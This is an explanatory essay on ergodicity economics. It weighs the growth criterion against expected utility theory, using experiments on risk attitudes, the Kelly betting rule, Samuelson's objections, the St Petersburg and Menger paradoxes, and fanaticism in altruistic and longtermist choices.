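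A more serious problem with Lawson's result is that his mixtures combine amounts of wealth, like a portfolio, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's combine probabilities. With three accounts that grow at 5%, 3% and 1% a year, the axiom against sudden jumps requires some mixture of the best and worst accounts to be worse than the middle one. But if someone puts even 1% of their money into the best account and leaves it there, that account eventually dominates and the total grows at nearly 5%. A growth-maximiser therefore prefers every such mixture to the middle account, so the axioms contradict each other when wealth is multiplicative. Lawson only sketches the proof of his main theorem, which would need different axioms to cover this case.

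### Do people change their utility function?

Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested Peters's prediction that people's apparent utility function changes with the dynamics of their wealth in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Their 18 participants in Copenhagen each took part on two days. Each day, a participant received 1,000 kroner, about $155, and watched abstract images change that sum. On one day, each image added or removed a fixed amount. On the other, each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, ranging from about a half to about two. Participants then lay in a brain scanner and made 312 choices between gambles, without seeing the results. Each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money.

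Meder and colleagues fitted the same family of utility functions that Toda uses, in which γ = 0 is linear and γ = 1 is logarithmic. The most likely values of γ were 0.15 for the additive day and 1.15 for the multiplicative day, close to the 0 and 1 that maximise growth. The raw choices fit this pattern less closely. In the 25 choices where linear and log utility predicted different choices, participants followed log utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, when they showed almost no preference for the linear choice.

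Doctor, Wakker and Wang object that the experiment compared growth maximisation with a static version of expected utility, although the participants faced a series of gambles that jointly determined what they were paid. Lawson reports that the critics would prefer a comparison with expected utility over several periods. In that version, an agent whose utility function never changes can still take more risk under additive dynamics than under multiplicative ones. Suppose a log-utility agent has $190 and can bet on a fair coin that adds $50 or takes $40. If he can play only once, he declines. If he can play twice, he accepts the first toss, because the second is worth taking if he wins and he can stop if he loses. If the coin instead multiplies his wealth by 24/19 or 15/19, the first toss has the same possible results, but he declines it however many rounds remain.

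The critics also suspect that the multiplicative gambles were more ambiguous and complex, which could make people cautious for reasons unrelated to growth. The cap of 2,000 kroner on each day's payout may also have affected the two days differently. Complexity makes it unlikely that participants followed the critics' preferred theory exactly. Lawson points out that doing so would require working backwards through every possible sequence of results, which is beyond most supercomputers.

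*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, reports a further experiment in which people became more cautious under multiplicative dynamics only when they had to decide quickly. If they were pursuing long-run growth, we would expect them to become more cautious when they had time to think as well.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026), Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, including Hulme and Peters, ran a larger version of the Copenhagen experiment. They registered their plans in advance and analysed the choices of 58 people, who each made 160 choices under each kind of dynamics. This time participants could always see their current wealth, and the result of each gamble changed it immediately. Their payment was proportional to their final wealth in the game.

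Estimated risk aversion was higher under multiplicative dynamics for all 58 participants. The pairs of estimates were also closer to the growth-maximising values of 0 and 1 than to any single value shared by both conditions. The statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards the group average, so the unanimity is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. But the shift was very large, and it appeared in both the first and second halves of the choices.

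The new design answers the objection about ambiguity fairly well, because participants could see how their wealth was changing and were about equally good at identifying the better image in both conditions. It answers the objection to static analysis less well. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that their expected utility model, in which each person has a fixed γ and evaluates each gamble one step ahead, is a specific interpretation of the theory. Their results count strongly against that model, but an agent who plans over many rounds with a fixed utility function could also behave differently in the two games. Ruling this out would require fitting a model of such an agent to the same choices.

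People who were more cautious than others in one condition tended to be more cautious in the other too, with a correlation of 0.44. The growth criterion does not explain these differences in caution between people.

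## What follows for the Kelly rule and for fanaticism?

The Kelly rule is the best-known application of the growth criterion, though it predates the criterion. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, asked how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that is offered repeatedly. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts his example of a horse race, in which a gambler who maximises expected wealth puts everything on a single horse and has nothing left once that horse loses. Kelly proposed maximising long-run growth instead, which under multiplicative dynamics means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Meder and colleagues see ergodic theory as a way to extend his rule to other dynamics.

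### The Kelly stake for Peters's coin

In Peters's coin toss the gambler has to expose his whole fortune or stay out. Suppose he can stake a fraction f of it instead. Heads then multiplies his wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the expected change in log wealth per round is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

The growth rate is highest where 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 0.25. With a quarter of his wealth at stake, a head and a tail together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, or about 0.6% growth a round. So a coin that ruins someone who stakes everything can still be a good bet at a smaller stake. At a stake of one half the growth disappears, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and beyond that wealth shrinks.

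For a gambler who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds:

| Stake | Growth per round | Mean | Median | Chance of a loss | Utility function that favours this stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.5% | $186 | $159 | 18% | −1/x |
| 25% (Kelly) | 0.6% | $346 | $186 | 31% | ln x |
| 50% | 0 | $1,181 | $100 | 46% | √x |
| 100% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 86% | x |

Each of these agents chooses the same stake in every round, however many rounds remain. (The figure for −1/x is rounded, and the linear agent would stake more than 100% if he could borrow.)

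### Is it enough to be almost certainly ahead?

The other justification for the Kelly stake, besides log utility, doesn't involve utility at all. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, quotes a version from the economist Harry Markowitz that says if one portfolio has a higher expected log return than another, then with probability one its owner eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss of the coin has a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half after 100 rounds, and a 96% chance after 1,000.

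The economist Paul Samuelson argued against this kind of reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty* in 1963. A lunch colleague had refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but offered to take a hundred such bets because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot accept the series if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. He should refuse the last bet, so he should also refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. The series is unlikely to lose money, but it could lose as much as $10,000.

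He later made the same objection to the Kelly rule, and the table shows why the objection is a serious one. After 100 rounds, the square-root agent values his own policy, which stakes half his wealth each round, the same as a certain $346. He values the Kelly policy the same as a certain $254. This gap widens with more rounds, even though the Kelly bettor becomes more likely to be ahead. The square-root agent knows he will probably end up behind, but he accepts this because when he does come out ahead, he is ahead by a lot.

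Samuelson also showed that choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose X gives a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, Y gives nothing, and Z gives a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X 74% of the time. Ranking options by long-run growth rate can't produce such a circle, because growth rates are numbers and can be put in order. The problem arises when someone defends a choice over a limited number of rounds by saying that it will probably end ahead.

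Ziemba, a longtime defender of Kelly betting, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of $1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and 166 of the 1,000 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest was left with $18. Betting half as much lowered the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145. Ziemba defends the rule on practical grounds, noting that many successful investors use it or a cautious fraction of it. That seems right as advice for people whose aims are close to Kelly's, but Samuelson never needed to deny that the rule suits such people.

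In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026) study the choices of agents with the family of utility functions that Toda used. They find that over a long horizon, a single frequency of good and bad rounds dominates expected utility, and for most of the family that frequency will almost certainly not occur. The agent with square-root utility stakes half his wealth on Peters's coin, which is the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads five times in nine. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least that often is below 10^−26. The agent with utility −1/x bets as if heads came up only 47% of the time. Only log utility avoids this distortion, so the typical history determines the choice. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether giving rare events so much weight is wise.

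### Is Kelly only log utility?

On the forum LessWrong, SimonM argued that the Kelly rule isn't just about log utility, and *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* replied that nearly every good argument for the rule assumes log utility somewhere. Repetition alone doesn't support the rule, since an agent with linear utility still stakes everything in every round. The economist Jan Mossin showed that agents with power utility functions, such as the square root, can treat each bet as if it were their last, so repetition doesn't push them towards the Kelly rule either.

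Another argument for the Kelly rule is that it gives the best median outcome. According to the reply, though, maximising the median is a terrible principle in general, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Its author concludes that Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, mostly because independent evidence suggests that people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money.

The reply accepts one argument from SimonM that doesn't need log utility: no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. This is true of rivals who stake a fixed fraction on Peters's coin, but not of every rival. Suppose someone stakes slightly more than a quarter of his wealth, raises his stake a little after each tail until he is ahead, and then copies the Kelly bettor. He has a 75% chance of leading after two rounds and 87.5% after three, though his leads are tiny and he occasionally falls well behind.

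### Does the growth criterion escape fanaticism?

If rare events drive the choices of most long-run investors but not those of the log investor, the growth criterion might seem to avoid fanaticism. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, some utility U is large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is unbounded above must accept this view. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the gamble is better whenever U is greater than u/p, and such a U always exists because utility has no upper limit.

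Kosonen retells a story in which the devil offers someone with a year to live ten happy years instead, with a 0.1% chance of immediate death. The devil then keeps offering ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die at once. Avoiding this result requires either refusing some trade, however much it adds to the prize, or denying that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

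The logarithm has no upper limit, so log utility is fanatical too. A log-utility agent prefers a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying wealth by 10^301,031, where wealth otherwise stays the same, to a sure doubling of wealth. In base 10, the gamble adds 10^−6 × 301,031 = 0.301031 to log wealth on average, while the doubling adds 0.301030. More generally, a chance p of multiplying wealth by M beats a sure multiplication by s whenever M is greater than s^(1/p).

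Repetition doesn't help. These averages are also the growth rates per round, so the growth criterion ranks the options the same way. After 1,000 rounds, the person who took the sure thing has doubled his money 1,000 times. The gambler has about a 0.1% chance of having won anything, and doesn't reach an even chance until about 693,000 rounds, however large the prize is.

This is consistent with what Eden and colleagues found. They hold the bets fixed and let the horizon grow, so the bets eventually show their typical behaviour. The argument for fanaticism allows arbitrarily small probabilities, so for any horizon there is a gamble whose probability is too small for its typical behaviour to appear in that time.

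A log-utility agent needs a far larger prize than a linear agent to accept a fanatical gamble. A linear agent would give up the sure doubling for a prize of only about a million times his wealth. For ordinary sums of money, the logarithm nearly eliminates fanaticism. A log-utility agent with $100,000 would pay about $3.45 for a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying his wealth by 10^15, which is far more money than exists. But under additive dynamics the growth criterion maximises expected wealth, so this protection disappears.

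For losses, the logarithm goes too far the other way. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything outweighs any possible gain. Someone who follows the rule literally must refuse a gamble that makes him a thousand times richer with a probability of 99.9999999% and otherwise leaves him with nothing. If every option carries some risk of total loss, they all score minus infinity, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 99% risk. Counting future earnings as wealth softens the problem, because bankruptcy then no longer means zero wealth. But losses that leave almost nothing still cause trouble, as they did in the critics' three-round example.

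### St Petersburg and Menger

Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, embraces the refusal to risk bankruptcy. He applies the growth criterion to the game in which the prize doubles with every toss until the coin shows heads. For a player with wealth w who pays c for a ticket, the growth rate per round is

g = Σ (½)ⁿ ln[(w − c + 2ⁿ⁻¹)/w],

where n is the number of tosses and the sum runs from n = 1 upwards. This is exactly the expected change in log utility. A player with $100 should pay up to about $4.36, and one with $1 million just under $11.

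Wealth changes after each ticket, so nobody plays exactly the same round twice. Peters answers that over a long enough life a person will face equivalent decisions again, and that the order of the gains and losses doesn't affect their product.

Peters's solution also depends on treating wealth as multiplicative, although the game's prizes are fixed sums. He calls this an additional assumption and defends it by arguing that people can reinvest what they win (Peters 2011). Without this assumption, the paradox returns. Samuelson pointed out that if a player can borrow freely and keeps buying tickets at a fixed price, the probability that he ends up as far ahead as he likes approaches one, however high the price.

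The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that the logarithm doesn't solve the problem, because one can make the prizes grow faster. Suppose the game raises the player's wealth from W to W × exp(2ⁿ) if heads first appears on toss n. Each possible length of the game then adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected gain in log utility, so the total is infinite. The same trick works for any unbounded utility function, so Menger concluded that utility must be bounded. Prominent economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Samuelson, accepted his argument.

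Peters replies that Menger made two mistakes. The first was to treat spending a whole fortune on a ticket as reckless, when even the worst result in Menger's game pays about 6.4 times the player's wealth. The second was to leave out the ticket's price. The logarithm falls without limit as the price approaches the point of bankruptcy, which for the growth criterion is W × exp(2), or about 7.4 times the player's wealth. The criterion therefore puts a finite limit on what the player should pay.

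The corrections are fair, but Menger's conclusion doesn't depend on the details Peters corrects. Consider a game that pays $1 unless the first 20 tosses are all tails, and exp(2ⁿ) dollars if they are. The expected logarithm is still infinite, so by this criterion someone with $1 million should pay all of it for a ticket, even though he has less than one chance in a million of getting back more than a dollar. Peters concedes that real people would be unwise to follow the criterion literally in games like Menger's, because it assumes they can play as often as they like. He calls such a game a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and thinks whether to take it is a moral decision that mathematics can't settle.

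### Single gambles and gambles with lives

That concession matters for fanaticism because the troubling gambles usually can't be repeated. Peters prefers to treat such a gamble as one episode in a longer life, but the rare prize is still unlikely to turn up in that time. Someone who accepts 1,000 different one-in-a-million gambles will probably win none. For such choices, the growth criterion either doesn't rank the options or ranks them as log utility does, without the long run that was supposed to justify that ranking.

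The problem is different for an altruist who cares equally about every life, because lives saved in one round add to those saved in earlier rounds instead of multiplying them. The dynamics are therefore additive. In one of Kosonen's examples, one charity saves one person for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The growth criterion favours the second charity, which saves ten people a round on average. It also favours a charity with a probability of 10^−26 of saving 10^27 people over the first, since this again saves ten on average, so here the criterion is as fanatical as plain expected value.

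Money that an altruist invests before giving it away grows multiplicatively. Suppose an altruist's foundation starts with $100, plays Peters's coin for 100 rounds and can save lives in proportion to what it has at the end. Staking everything each round saves about 38 times as many lives on average as the Kelly stake, though it will probably save almost none. If the altruist's values are linear in lives saved, the growth criterion gives him no reason to prefer the Kelly stake, even though that stake will probably leave the foundation richer. A better reason for caution is that the first donations to a cause usually achieve more than later ones, which gives the altruist an ordinary concave utility function for money.

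Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, have hoped that ergodicity could restrain longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. They consider a button with a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending it. Expected happiness rises with every press, but someone who keeps pressing will almost certainly destroy the world. They propose using expected value for single or additive choices, and time averages when risks are repeated and multiplicative.

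Critics answer that this is an argument against risk neutrality, which expected utility theory never required. If the value of happiness rises with its square root, one press has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the button alone, so even a single press is a mistake. The proposal permits one press, because it evaluates a single choice by expected value. Two presses give a 26% chance of quadrupling the world's happiness and a 74% chance of ending it. Here the proposal is less stable than expected utility theory, because its verdict depends on whether one describes the presses as a single gamble or as the start of a series.

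It also offers little guidance on extinction, which longtermists worry about most. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk of either 1% or 0.01% a century, it eventually dies out with probability one. The long-run growth rate of anything that depends on survival is therefore minus infinity in both cases, even though humanity's expected survival time is 100 centuries at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower.

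### Other ways to avoid fanaticism

Menger's remedy, bounded utility, blocks fanaticism. If no outcome can be worth more than 1, a sure outcome worth 0.9 is better than every gamble with less than a 90% chance of success. Kosonen notes that a very high bound can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. A stranger problem arises if the bound applies to the total value of the universe. How much good we should try to do on Earth could then depend on how many happy people live on a distant planet that we can't affect, because they bring the total closer to the limit.

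The other common remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This fits the idea behind the Kelly rule better than the logarithm does. Someone who has 1,000 rounds left and wants to be almost certain of finishing ahead will take the sure doubling over the one-in-a-million gamble, even if the gamble has the higher growth rate. But ignoring small probabilities is dangerous when they add up. A one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible if taken once, but someone who takes it a million times has a 63% chance of dying.

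Ignoring small probabilities can also bring back Samuelson's circle. Imagine 100 lottery tickets arranged in a ring. They pay $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $99 in order around the ring, and a random draw decides which ticket pays $0. Each ticket pays $1 more than the one before it in 99 draws out of 100, and $99 less in the remaining one. Someone who ignores 1% chances will pay 50 cents at every step to swap his ticket for the next. After 100 swaps he has spent $50 and holds the ticket he started with.
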